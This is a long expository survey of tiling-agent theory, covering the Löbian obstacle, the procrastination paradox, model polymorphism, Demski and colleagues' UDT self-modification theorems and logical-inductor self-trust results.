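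Suppose M₁ reasons in T₅ and wants to build M₂, which reasons in T₄. M₂ will act only if T₄ proves that its action leads to G. The axioms of T₅ imply that whatever T₄ proves is true, so M₁ can conclude that M₂'s action will lead to G without knowing which action M₂ will choose. M₂ can then build M₃ in the same way, but M₃ must reason in T₃ or something weaker.

| Agent | Theory it reasons in | Strongest theory it can approve for a successor |
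|---|---|---|
| M₁ | T₅ | T₄ |
| M₂ | T₄ | T₃ |
| M₃ | T₃ | T₂ |
| M₄ | T₂ | T₁ |
| M₅ | T₁ | T₀ |
| M₆ | T₀ | none |

After five handovers, M₆ can still act in the world but has no levels left for a successor. Starting at a higher level only postpones this. An agent that rewrote itself once a second would use up a million levels in less than 12 days. Starting with a theory above all the numbered ones doesn't help, because the first handover must be to a numbered theory, which has only finitely many levels below it.

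The chain is also a problem for self-improvement because each successor can prove less mathematics than its maker, even if it is faster and knows more about the world. For example, M₁ can prove that T₄ is consistent, but M₂ cannot.

### A button that nobody presses

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found ways to continue the chain forever while keeping every agent's theory at or above a chosen strength. One method, called Marcello's Waterfall after Herreshoff, uses an infinite series of different theories. Each theory proves that the next is sound, meaning that everything the next theory proves is true. No theory has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

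However, these agents can put off a task forever. Suppose the goal is for one of them to press a button, no matter when. Agent *i* reasons in theory Tᵢ, where *i* now increases along the chain. It presses the button at step *i* unless Tᵢ proves that a later agent will do so.

1. Agent *i* considers agent *i* + 1, which will either press the button or find a proof in its own theory that a later agent will.
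2. If agent *i* + 1 presses it, then an agent later than *i* has pressed it.
3. If agent *i* + 1 finds a proof, the proof is correct, since Tᵢ proves that the next theory is sound. A later agent will again press the button.
4. Tᵢ therefore proves that a later agent will press the button, so agent *i* leaves it alone.

Every agent can reason in this way, so nobody ever presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*. All the theories prove that some later agent will press the button, which is false. They are still consistent, because none of them proves that the press will happen at any particular step.

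Yudkowsky records the general result in a note from a December 2013 workshop and credits it to Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, all of them have only *nonstandard models*. They can be true only of number systems that contain infinitely large "numbers" as well as 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the button example, the press would happen at one of these infinite steps, which no agent ever reaches.

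The paradox depends partly on the goal. In the discussion *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant calls it a problem of infinite buck-passing and suggests that discounting would probably remove it. Suppose pressing at step *t* is worth 0.9ᵗ. Each agent then loses a tenth of the value by waiting one more step, and pressing after a very long delay is worth little more than never pressing. Without discounting, pressing is worth the same after any finite delay, and the value is lost only if no agent ever presses.

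The same participant doubts that people want to discount in this way. Few would think a wonderful civilisation that lasts some fixed number of steps is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. The participant also gives what appears to be Soares's reason for taking the paradox seriously. People can see that they should press the button at once, so a formal theory that doesn't reach this conclusion has failed to capture some sound human reasoning about infinite situations.

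A modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids the paradox by requiring only that the next theory be consistent. This is enough for goals such as "no explosion ever happens" when a finite calculation would reveal any explosion. If the calculation shows an explosion, a consistent theory cannot prove that there will be none. Consistency alone cannot establish that somebody will eventually press a button.

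### Parametric polymorphism

The other main remedy lets every generation use the same theory. *Parametric polymorphism*, later renamed model polymorphism, adds a symbol κ that stands for a whole number but has no definite value. In one formulation, the theory T(κ) consists of PA and, for every property φ, the axiom

if κ > 0 and T(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

When the agent's own theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that statement only for κ − 1. Löb's theorem does not apply, because it concerns inferring the exact statement that was proved.

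The theory is also safe to use, because its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so all theorems are true. If κ is 1, the axioms mean that anything the theory proves about κ holds for 0, which follows from the first case. Repeating this step covers 2, 3 and every later number.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps. It wants to hand over to an exact copy after one safe step. If κ is 0, it has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the copy will act only if T(κ) proves its action safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the action is then safe for at least κ − 1 steps. The first safe step brings the total to at least κ, so the agent may hand over. The copy can use the same argument to hand over to another copy, and this can continue indefinitely.

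The method also gets the agent to press the button. Let the goal be to press it within κ steps, where κ = 0 means now. A proof that the agent could leave the press to its successor would have to hold when κ is 0, but it would fail there because nobody would have pressed the button yet. The agent therefore presses it now. A designer who wants to allow a delay has to specify the maximum delay in the goal.

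One drawback is that the goal must include a countdown. An outside observer can see that the proof of safety for κ steps holds for every finite κ, but the agent cannot reach that conclusion by trusting its successors. If the goal has no countdown, the agent has no such trust to rely on.

Demski describes another drawback. If the agent sees a copy of itself take an action in an identical situation, it would save effort by doing the same. But from the copy's proof that the action is safe for κ steps, the agent can infer safety for only κ − 1 steps, and its own rule requires κ. It can therefore trust a copy's future decisions, but not one that bears on what it should do now. According to Demski, Yudkowsky objected that the agent still wants its successor to differ from itself, and merely relies on the passage of time to make it different.

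It is not obvious that an agent should imitate its copy. A reader of Demski's summary pointed out that Omega could tell the agent, "You are about to take this action." If the agent took this as evidence that the action had been proved safe, Omega could make it do anything. Demski then limited the problem to a copy that has reached its decision without imitating anyone. The agent can then still benefit from imitation, and some agent will have checked the action.

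Weaver's method for successors that act also uses a number without a definite value. Each handover adds one more layer of "it is assertible that" to what the selector can prove about the goal. If the limits on these layers were ordinary numbers, M₁ might accept four layers, M₂ three, and so on, and the chain would again run out. Weaver replaces these numbers with constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, and adds equations making each constant one more than the next. Any finite set of these equations has a solution in whole numbers, so adding all of them creates no contradiction. But no whole numbers satisfy the infinite list, since they would have to fall forever without reaching zero.

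The result is weaker than it looks because M₁ proves only that success is assertible κ₁ layers deep. Weaver's theorem about false statements covers definite numbers of layers, and he assumes that a version of it holds for the extended system. He also thinks the problem as posed is unlikely to have a solution without nonstandard features of this kind.

### The proof-based programme since 2015

When Fallenstein and Soares wrote their paper, researchers already had ways around both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but none that they considered final. In *New report* (2015), which announced the paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described formal proof as the best model of abstract reasoning then available. MIRI acknowledged that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but the work was meant to produce ideas that would also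 apply to more realistic agents.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard questions the value of proof. A proof about the outside world has to assume how probable different observations are and how reliable the agent's memory is, so he argues that it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions. He is right about any goal in the outside world. A selector could still prove that its successor's program always applies a certain test, but it would need those assumptions to conclude that passing the test achieves the goal.

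Later research on tiling has moved towards agents that use probabilities. As Armstrong noted, these agents do not face the Löbian obstacle. Some work on logical agents has continued. LessWrong's page on *Tiling Agents* lists an early draft from 2015 on agents whose logic tolerates contradictions, and James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* from May 2025.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids the obstacle by changing what the agent knows about itself. Its agents know only true things, have strong evidence for their beliefs and do not believe contradictions, but do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem needs certain conditions on knowledge or belief, and the logic drops enough of them that the theorem no longer follows. The paper describes these agents as more like humans, who also have imperfect information.

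Even if Löb's theorem is blocked, a selector still needs grounds to trust its successor. It is also doubtful that a program should lack knowledge of what it knows, since a program that stores its proofs can look them up and confirm that it has them. If its knowledge consists of what it can prove in a theory containing PA, Löb's theorem applies to it again.

Amin's work on self-modifying programming languages, *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), takes a more practical approach. One component, which may be a language model, proposes a change, and a separate small, trusted program checks a proof about that change. The proposer can be unreliable because the system admits a change only if the proof passes.

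In Amin's example, the system admits a change only if everything that already worked still works as before. The original language gives no meaning to using a number as if it were a function. One proposed change makes this mean multiplication, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24. The system admits this change because existing results, such as 1 + 2 = 3, stay the same. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because there is no valid proof that the change meets the condition.

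The rule can change, but only through a check one level up, and the rule for that check can change only through a check at the next level, and so on. This is one answer to the regress of gates that Wang and colleagues left unsolved. But the trusted proof checker stays in place, and Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions. The example rule also risks lock-in, because it would block the correction of an established result that was wrong from the start.

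Because the checker reads each proof, it never has to assume that whatever a later checker proves will be true. The system therefore avoids the Löbian obstacle by not replacing its own foundation. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* similarly suggested that AI research assume a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, general enough for the system beneath it to become very powerful. The commenter thought this might make good behaviour easier to prove, but that full self-improvement to superintelligence would still require dealing with the obstacle. The suggestion is reasonable if the designer can keep that top level out of the successor's reach, as the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine tried to do with their checking program.

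## Showing that an expected-utility agent has no reason to modify itself

Demski replied to this suggestion in the comments under *Seeking Collaborators*, saying he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe, and he thinks expected value is a better way to model agents. *Understanding Trust*, in which Demski and colleagues study which properties tile, follows this approach. They describe its theorems, which concern UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1, as mathematical sketches.

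They define trust this way: a selector trusts a successor if it would not prefer to modify the successor when it had the chance. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. For example, an agent might not want to change any single response of its later self but still want to replace the whole program. The definition also covers trust between different agents, such as a human who has to decide whether to rely on an AI system.

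### Soldering and pretending to solder

The formalism begins with a set of observations, which include the agent's memory, and a separate set of actions for each observation. A *policy-point* is an observation paired with an action. Some actions are self-modifying, which means they force certain policy-points into the agent's policy. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't change the agent. In the paper's example, a robot alters its own circuits with a soldering iron, and the counterpart is to pretend to solder so well that no observer can tell the difference.

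Suppose the robot's policy is to solder at noon and clean in the evening, but the new circuit will make it recharge in the evening instead. We can see what the policy amounts to by replacing soldering with pretending to solder, and cleaning with recharging.

| | Noon | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Policy as written | solder | clean |
| Effective policy | pretend to solder | recharge |

If a forced action is also self-modifying, one repeats the replacement until no self-modification remains. For a policy π, the result is the *effective policy* eff(π), which behaves outwardly just as π does.

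The replacements must produce the same result in any order. Suppose a policy includes two soldering jobs, one at noon that forces the robot to recharge in the evening, and one in the evening that forces it to clean at noon. If one replaces the noon job first, the robot pretends to solder at noon and recharges in the evening, whereas if one replaces the evening job first, it cleans at noon and pretends to solder in the evening. The results differ only because the evening job changes the past. Demski and colleagues require the description of each decision problem to exclude such cases, though they are not convinced that this is the best way to handle time.

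The formalism also leaves out self-modifications that inspect the current policy before deciding what to change, and it assumes that all others succeed.

### What the environment may respond to

No agent can tile in every environment, because an environment could reward agents for rewriting themselves. Every tiling theorem therefore needs a *fairness assumption*, which limits what the environment may reward or punish. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can choose another direction, but unfair to punish it for running on one kind of processor or being written in C++ instead of Python.

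Their first version, Policy Fairness, requires two policies to have the same expected utility whenever they have the same effective policy:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[U | π₁] = E[U | π₂].

The robot must therefore expect the same utility from both rows of the table. This excludes an Omega that rewards self-modification itself, and Wei Dai's program K, which cooperates only with players that have turned themselves into K.

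Policy Fairness permits more than the corresponding assumption of Everitt and colleagues, who let the environment respond only to what the agent actually does. Under Policy Fairness, utility may depend on the whole effective policy, including responses to observations that the agent never makes. Counterfactual mugging and deterrence are therefore both fair problems. Suppose an opponent will attack unless it expects retaliation, an attack lowers the agent's utility by 50, and retaliating lowers it by another 20. After an attack, an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory does not retaliate, because retaliating would leave it with −70 instead of −50. An opponent who foresees this will attack, so the agent would gain 50 by installing a circuit that retaliates automatically and thereby deters the attack.

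An updateless agent compares the two responses from its standpoint before the attack. If it would retaliate, no attack comes and it loses nothing; otherwise it loses 50. It is therefore already disposed to retaliate and doesn't need the circuit. The theorems are meant to show when this holds in general.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

UDT 1.1 selects the policy with the highest expected utility according to its earlier beliefs. Theorem 1 shows that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

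1. Take any policy π that includes a self-modifying action.
2. Its effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so there is nothing left to eliminate, and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. For every self-modifying policy there is thus an equally good policy that does not modify the agent.

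The word "strictly" matters because the agent may still solder when the two policies tie. By its own beliefs, it loses no expected utility by doing so. But a designer might want to keep the original circuits, for instance because she can inspect them more easily, and she would then need a separate rule for breaking ties.

Demski and colleagues do not find the theorem very satisfying. A single maximisation settles every response, so no stage of the agent ever has to trust another. Even if the agent repeated the maximisation before each action, it would do no significant reasoning about its other stages. They also think it is infeasible to build a powerful agent that works out all its responses in one computation. A real agent has to do new thinking when it meets a situation, and by the Vingean principle its earlier stages often cannot predict the result.

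### The two-button game

UDT 1.0 looks more promising for this purpose because it chooses one response at a time and may be uncertain about the others. But this uncertainty can give it a reason to modify itself. In the paper's example, an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

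Let *q* be the probability the agent gives to its other press being red, whichever button it presses now. The payoffs have the same pattern as in the earlier experiment with a coin and a choice between 10 and 20 dollars, so the agent again settles for the smaller prize, here by pressing red, if *q* is above two thirds. If *q* is 0.9, pressing red has an expected value of 4.50 dollars and pressing green 1 dollar. But in this game one choice comes before the other, so the agent could use the first to control the second. If it can press green while soldering a circuit that will press green next time, this is worth 10 dollars, so it strictly prefers to modify itself.

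The problem arises only because the experimenter announces the second round. If the two rounds looked identical to the agent, a single policy-point would cover both presses. Green would then be worth 10 and red 5, and UDT 1.0 would press green every time.

Theorem 2 excludes such cases by also assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, considered by itself, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action after the same observation. The agent therefore can't be stuck with an inferior policy in which each response is the best available given the others.

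With this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

1. Suppose that after some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action *m* to every ordinary action. Its policy π* then includes *m*.
2. By Policy Fairness, eff(π*) is as good as π*.
3. By Policy Coordination, the action that eff(π*) prescribes after this observation is at least as good as *m*.
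4. That action is an ordinary one, which contradicts the first step.

In the two-button game with *q* at 0.9, the argument fails at step 3. If the agent presses green and solders, the effective policy is to press green while pretending to solder, and then to press green again. That complete policy is worth 10 dollars, but pressing green while pretending to solder is worth only 1 dollar by itself, because the agent still expects to press red the second time.

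The theorem is correct but explains little. Demski and colleagues complain that the agent trusts itself because of a bold and unjustifiable assumption that its decisions are good, not because of anything about how it makes them. A designer who wants to know whether her agent would leave its later choices alone would first have to show that those choices are consistent with each other, which is most of what she wanted to know.

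### The assumptions of Theorem 3

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from assumptions about what the agent knows about its own decision rule. Let V(*a*) be the expected utility if the agent now does *a*, and V(*a*, *b*) the expected utility if it also responds with *b* to some other observation, which is easiest to think of as a later one. As always in UDT, these values come from the agent's earlier beliefs. Let *m* be a self-modifying action, *m̂* the pretended version, and *f* the later action that *m* forces. The *best pair* is the ordinary action *a* now and the action *b* later that together give the highest V(*a*, *b*).

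The theorem has five assumptions.

- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each self-modifying action forces exactly one response, to an observation other than the present one. The forced response is not itself self-modifying.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then taking the forced action anyway, so V(*m*) = V(*m̂*, *f*).
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* The "argmax" is the option with the highest value. If the agent assumes that it will later do whatever the best pair prescribes, and responds to this as well as it can now, it must expect at least the value of the best pair.
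- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one that the best pair prescribes.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will later take whichever action looks best by itself, since this is the rule of UDT 1.0. It need not know which action that is.

The last three depend on the difference between naming an action and describing it. A shopper can expect to buy "whichever pan turns out to be best" without knowing which pan that is. Similarly, the agent can form an expectation about "whichever action my rule picks" before it applies the rule. The paper distinguishes the two with special quotation marks because an agent that reasons with descriptions does not have to predict its later actions.

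### The chain of inequalities

The proof starts from the value of soldering and ends with the value of the best ordinary action. The value on each line is at least as large as the one before.

1. V(*m*), the value of soldering now.
2. V(*m̂*, *f*), the value of pretending now and taking the forced action later. By Fine-Grained Fairness this equals line 1. Limited Self-Modification ensures that there is only one forced action to consider.
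3. The highest V(*a*, *f*) for any ordinary action *a*. Pretending to solder is one of these actions, so the maximum cannot be lower than line 2.
4. The value of the best pair. The forced action *f* is one of the possible later actions, so allowing all of them cannot lower the maximum.
5. The highest expected utility of doing some ordinary *a* now and "whatever the best pair prescribes" later. This step needs Faith in Joint Argmax.
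6. The highest expected utility of doing some ordinary *a* now and "whatever looks best by itself" later. By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that the two descriptions pick out the same action, so the value does not change.
7. The highest V(*a*) for any ordinary action *a*. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already takes for granted that it will do what looks best by itself. Assuming it again makes no difference.

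Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. The argument works for any self-modifying action of the permitted kind, so the agent never strictly prefers one. The paper's printed proof calls two of the assumptions by different names, "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and "Weak Action Coordination".

In the two-button game, suppose the agent expects green to look best by itself in the second round. Every line is then worth 10 dollars, and the agent can press green without soldering anything. Now suppose it is sure that red will look best. Lines 1 to 5 are still worth 10 dollars, because the best pair is green and green. But line 6 is worth only 5 dollars, the most the agent can earn if it presses red later. Action Coordination is false in this case, and the agent has a reason to solder.

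Theorem 3 still assumes that the agent's choices fit together, but its assumption is weaker than Theorem 2's. The agent also has to reason about its own rule to reach the conclusion. Demski and colleagues regard Theorem 3 as a real improvement because the agent can trust its later choices without knowing them beforehand.

An appendix gives an earlier version of the theorem with a stricter condition on coordination, under which learning one response never changes which other response is best. The two-button game violates this condition whatever the agent believes, because red is the best answer to red and green is the best answer to green. The version in the main text can handle the game when the agent's expectations are good, but the appendix version has a slightly stronger conclusion, that soldering is never better than pretending to solder.

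In writing notes from October 2025, Demski traces *Communication & Trust*, the follow-up paper, to Garrabrant's idea for improving the theorems through "communication" between instances of UDT. The two-button game suggests how communication might help. If the agent could leave itself a reliable note of the first button it pressed, a note reading "green" would make green the better second press, however pessimistic the agent had been before. If the agent knows it will respond this way, it can press green at the start and earn 10 dollars without soldering.

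### Knowing the value of a choice before making it

Demski and colleagues criticise Faith in Joint Argmax more than any other assumption. When the agent considers "whatever the best pair prescribes", it must already assign this a value at least as high as that of the actual best pair. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. It would be reasonable to require only that the agent know an argmax picks the option with the highest value.

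Suppose a chess program estimates that its best next move has a 70 per cent chance of winning, but that the move its search will pick has only a 60 per cent chance, because its searches sometimes miss the best move. If it could force the move it rates at 70 per cent, it would expect to gain ten percentage points, so it would prefer that to leaving the decision to its later self.

An agent with unlimited computing power doesn't have this problem, because it can work out which move the search will pick and so gives the description and the move the same value. But this agent can also predict everything it will do, so it has little need for a theorem about trusting unpredictable choices. The theorem would be most useful for a limited agent, but that is also where the assumption is most doubtful. Demski and colleagues themselves describe the assumption as almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

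A small error in this assumption does limited damage. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their paper, repeats the argument with such an error. It shows that if the description falls short of the best pair by at most ε, a self-modifying action can beat the best ordinary action by at most ε, because the other steps don't enlarge the error. In the chess example, if the other assumptions hold, the program could gain at most ten percentage points from one modification.

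An error in the opposite direction does not affect the theorem, since the assumption only sets a minimum. If the chess program assigned "the move my search will pick" a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would have no reason to interfere, even if its searches found terrible moves. Theorem 3 therefore gives conditions under which an agent will leave itself alone. A designer who wants to know whether the agent *should* leave itself alone also has to check that its expectations are accurate.

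Demski and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that the agent has to reason so much about itself. Several assumptions place one expectation inside another, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. They suggest using a framework by Christiano and others that allows such reasoning without contradiction. However, no feasible computation can implement that framework, so the improved theorem would still be somewhat unrealistic.

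*Seeking Collaborators* describes a similar difficulty with reflective oracles, which let agents form beliefs about themselves and about others like them. Using them requires assuming that a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. An agent with this ability could foresee its successor's actions in detail, so a tiling theorem based on reflective oracles would not explain how an agent can trust a successor it cannot predict.

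### Changing more than one response

Limited Self-Modification excludes most of what people usually mean by self-modification, because the theorem allows a selector to change only one response, and installing a new program changes many at once.

A longer version of the two-button game shows why this restriction matters. Suppose there are three rounds, with 10 dollars for pressing green every time and 5 for pressing red every time, and the agent is almost certain that its other presses will be red. Forcing one later press to green gains nothing, because the remaining press will still be red. For any two of the three rounds, the best pair is red and red, which is also what looks best in each round by itself. The assumptions about pairs of choices therefore hold to within a tiny error. But if the agent could force both later presses to green, it would raise its winnings from 5 to 10 dollars.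 An agent can satisfy every other condition of Theorem 3, or very nearly, and still have a strong motive to change more than one later choice at once.

Demski and colleagues agree that the restriction is severe. They expect that researchers can weaken it considerably but that some limit will remain, particularly for agents that learn. An agent that permanently changes infinitely many of its responses will never have seen all the consequences, so it cannot learn from experience whether such changes are good.

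### Early rewiring and later choices

Before the paper came out, Demski had only conjectured that UDT tiles. A commenter on one of his essays replied that this was probably false, because an agent's earlier and later stages make different decisions, and the agent may believe that these decisions correlate with different things. The earlier stage would not want the later one to act on correlations that the earlier stage does not share.

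The commenter relied on an example from Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*. Alice and Bob each build a program, and the two programs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can pay 1 dollar to give the other side 10 dollars. Alice can build a program that always defects or one that chooses updatelessly, using Alice's earlier beliefs. Neither side will see or predict what the other does. Alice follows evidential decision theory and thinks Bob is equally likely to build an updateless program or a defector. She is almost certain that two updateless programs would make the same choice, but she believes that her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob builds or what his program does.

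Alice's updateless program would cooperate, because it would treat its own cooperation as evidence that Bob's updateless program, if there is one, cooperates too. Cooperating is then worth 4 dollars (half of 10, minus 1), and defecting is worth about nothing. But if Alice expects an updateless program of Bob's to cooperate, she will receive 5 dollars on average whatever she builds. She therefore builds the defector, which leaves her with 5 dollars, rather than the updateless program, which would leave her with 4.

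Finnveden suspects that this generalises. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would want its successor to help the agents that the *parent* was correlated with when it made the change, and to look for evidence about who they were. The successor's behaviour would continue to depend on the parent's circumstances at one moment, as with the causal agent that rewrote itself at 7 a.m. The argument assumes that nobody can observe or predict anybody else. If Alice and Bob could see each other's programs, the updateless program would be much better.

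The commenter thought the argument would also work against a parent that is already updateless. Suppose Alice follows UDT 1.0 and will play the game herself later. She can now solder in a circuit that will make her defect, and her beliefs link Bob's choice only to her later choice. Soldering is worth 5 dollars. Pretending to solder and then defecting by choice is worth about nothing, because her later defection is evidence that Bob will defect, but Fine-Grained Fairness requires the two values to be equal. If she leaves herself unmodified, she will cooperate and expect 4 dollars, so she prefers to solder.

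Demski answered that tiling arguments always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is under what conditions an agent tiles. Excluding this example requires assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. He called this a big assumption, but the kind he would expect to need. In a fair environment, outcomes do not depend on how an agent arrives at its policy, which Demski, quoting Yudkowsky, called its "rituals of cognition". Demski counts whether the agent decides early or late as part of how it arrives at its policy, so he did not think the example was much of a problem for UDT.

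The commenter agreed that the assumption would defeat the counterexample but would not rely on the assumption in practice. Suppose a person decides whether to program an early AI system to take a certain action, and a thousand years later the system has become a superintelligence and faces the same decision. The person's decision probably correlates mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences. This is a serious objection to applying the theorem when a human selects an AI successor, one of the uses Demski and colleagues have in mind. The assumption is easier to accept when one program decides at noon what it will do in the evening, because much the same computation produces both decisions.

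Demski treats such assumptions as part of a sanity check. He thinks researchers should prove that a decision theory tiles in easy cases, then check whether it still behaves somewhat reasonably when the assumptions fail. He would count it as a success if UDT stopped tiling but chose its successor sensibly. It is not obvious whether Alice's choice would pass this test. She chooses the best option given her beliefs, but if Bob reasons the same way, both build defectors and earn nothing, whereas two updateless programs would have earned them $9 each.

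## Extending the result to agents with limited computation

In their theorems, Demski and colleagues judge every choice, early or late, by one fixed set of beliefs. This suits an agent that knows from the start everything its beliefs imply, because such an agent changes its mind only when it observes something. By probability theory, its expectation today then equals the average of the expectations it might hold tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. The selector therefore has no reason to expect its successor's estimates to be too high or too low.

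This guarantee does not apply to a successor that has thought for longer but observed nothing new. Suppose the selector values action A at 10 and action B at 8, but it has made an arithmetic error, and A is worth only 5. The successor will find the error and choose B. A selector that foresaw this choice, but not the reason for it, would count it as a loss of 2 and want to force A. A logically omniscient selector would never have made the error, so proofs that assume logical omniscience do not cover this case. A limited selector needs some general reason to believe that its successor's changes of mind will be improvements if it is to let the successor choose freely.

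### What an inductor expects of its later beliefs

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, supply such a reason for logical inductors. They compare the beliefs at stage *n* with those at a later stage *d*(*n*), where *d* can be any function that is not too hard to compute, such as *n* + 1 or 2ⁿ. For any series of quantities Xₙ that a fast program can write down, they prove that the difference between

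Eₙ[Xₙ] and Eₙ[the expectation of Xₙ at stage *d*(*n*)]

tends to zero. For instance, stage *n* might give a statement a probability of 0.6 and think that the later stage will give it either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances. It cannot keep expecting an average of 0.7, because a trader could then buy shares at 60 cents and expect to sell them for 70.

By their self-trust theorem, which goes further, if stage *n* learned that the later stage will give a statement a probability above *p*, it would, roughly, give the statement a probability of at least about *p*. The condition is fully met only if the later probability exceeds *p* by some small margin, and partially met within that margin. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this qualification as limited-precision access to the later beliefs.

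The blur is necessary because of statements like "stage *d*(*n*) will give this statement a probability below one half". Without the blur, stage *n* could condition on the later probability being one half or more. The statement would then be false, so stage *n* would give it a probability of 0. With the blur, the later probability can settle so close to one half that the condition gets almost no weight.

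The Löbian obstacle rules out the corresponding principle for an agent that relies on proofs. An inductor that reasons about Peano arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction among proofs up to any computable length, but it never becomes certain that there is no contradiction among proofs of all lengths.

This gives a selector a reason to accept the estimates of a successor that is a later stage of the same inductor. But the theorems describe the long run, and early beliefs can be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for two statements. On day 17 it assigns a probability of 0.01 to one of them and 0.12 to both being true. The usual formula for conditional probability then gives 12, so their definition caps the result at 1.

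An agent can also trust its later estimates without trusting its later choices. In a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of π, the agent at stage 10 can agree that it will know the digit better at stage 1,024 and still want its stage 1,024 self to pay.

### From later beliefs to later choices

An early tiling theorem for logical inductors uses the result about expectations to show that an agent can come to trust its own later choices. The agent picks 0 or 1 on every turn forever, and a known formula turns the whole sequence of actions into a utility. A long enough run of early actions must determine the utility to any desired precision, so later choices matter less and less. The theorem rescales the utility at each turn by how much it can still change, which keeps the result from becoming trivial. The agent puts 0 and then 1 into the formula and picks whichever has the higher expected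 value.

The theorem compares the agent with a program B whose choices a fast computation can work out in advance. For any fixed number of turns *k*, the expected gain from letting B choose the next *k* actions tends to zero or becomes negative. The proof is by induction on *k*.

1. Over one turn, the agent rates its own choice at least as high as B's, because it takes the action it rates highest.
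2. Suppose B has no advantage over *k* turns, and consider *k* + 1.
3. On the last of these turns, the agent's later self would also rate its own choice at least as high as B's.
4. The agent expects its later estimates to match its present ones on average. It therefore expects no loss from replacing B's last choice with its own.
5. That leaves B in charge for only *k* turns, where it has no advantage.

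The agent can use the formula for utility to work out afterwards what a different action would have earned. Without the formula, it would have to estimate utility conditional on sequences of actions it almost never takes. If it departs from its usual choice on 1 per cent of turns, five departures in a row have a probability of one in ten billion. An error of one in a hundred billion in the joint estimate would shift the conditional estimate by 0.1. But the formula takes only the agent's actions as input, so it cannot represent a predictor whose forecast depends on the agent. The agent learns to cross Troll Bridge, but it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and cannot handle counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. The theorem therefore does not cover the problems that people developed updateless choice to handle.

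The inductor's traders also need a list of the agent's past actions to find the right statement to bet on, because the number of possible histories doubles every turn and passes a trillion after 40 turns. The agent could instead refer to its past as "whatever my program did", but a later self that had forgotten B's turns would assume it had made its usual choices. Its estimates would then concern a different history, so the earlier self could not rely on them.

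B must be predictable, so its choices cannot depend on the inductor's later probabilities or, in practice, on a complicated environment. The agent learns to prefer itself only over programs it can simulate completely, but a selector most needs help with successors it cannot simulate.

The most demanding condition requires the agent to value "whatever action I take" as highly as the specific action that looks best, even immediately after B has made several choices. This condition fails if an opponent predicts the agent's action and punishes it. The agent then rates actions 0 and 1 at one half each, because the action it did not take would always have been rewarded, but it rates "whatever I take" at zero. Even without such an opponent, the agent has little evidence about situations it normally avoids, such as running on rewritten code.

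Finally, *k* cannot grow with time. Each extra turn adds another approximate equality to the proof, and if the number of equalities keeps growing, they may never all hold closely at the same stage. An expected loss of 0.001 per turn adds up to at most 0.01 over ten turns, but over a thousand turns it could reach 1, the full range of a scale from 0 to 1. A selector that hands over control permanently needs to be able to trust its successor for longer than any fixed *k* turns.

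### Looking one step ahead

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* is a later proof sketch meant to avoid long chains of trust. At each step, the agent chooses an action together with the program that will make the next choice. The sketch argues from four assumptions that an agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well by choosing another maximiser as by choosing any other program.

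- *Equal abstract and concrete value.* The agent values "whatever I do" the same as the action it will actually take. An agent that conditions on its own action can satisfy this even against the opponent who punishes predictable choices, because it rates every option at zero.
- *Fairness.* Learning that a maximiser made a certain choice is no worse news than learning that some other program made it.
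- *Strategy stealing.* By the time the agent acts, it can compute what each rival program would do next.
- *Conditional trust in future beliefs.* For the relevant suppositions φ, Eₙ₋₁[U | φ] = Eₙ₋₁[Eₙ[U] | φ]. In words, what the agent expects if φ holds is also what it expects its next stage to estimate if φ holds.

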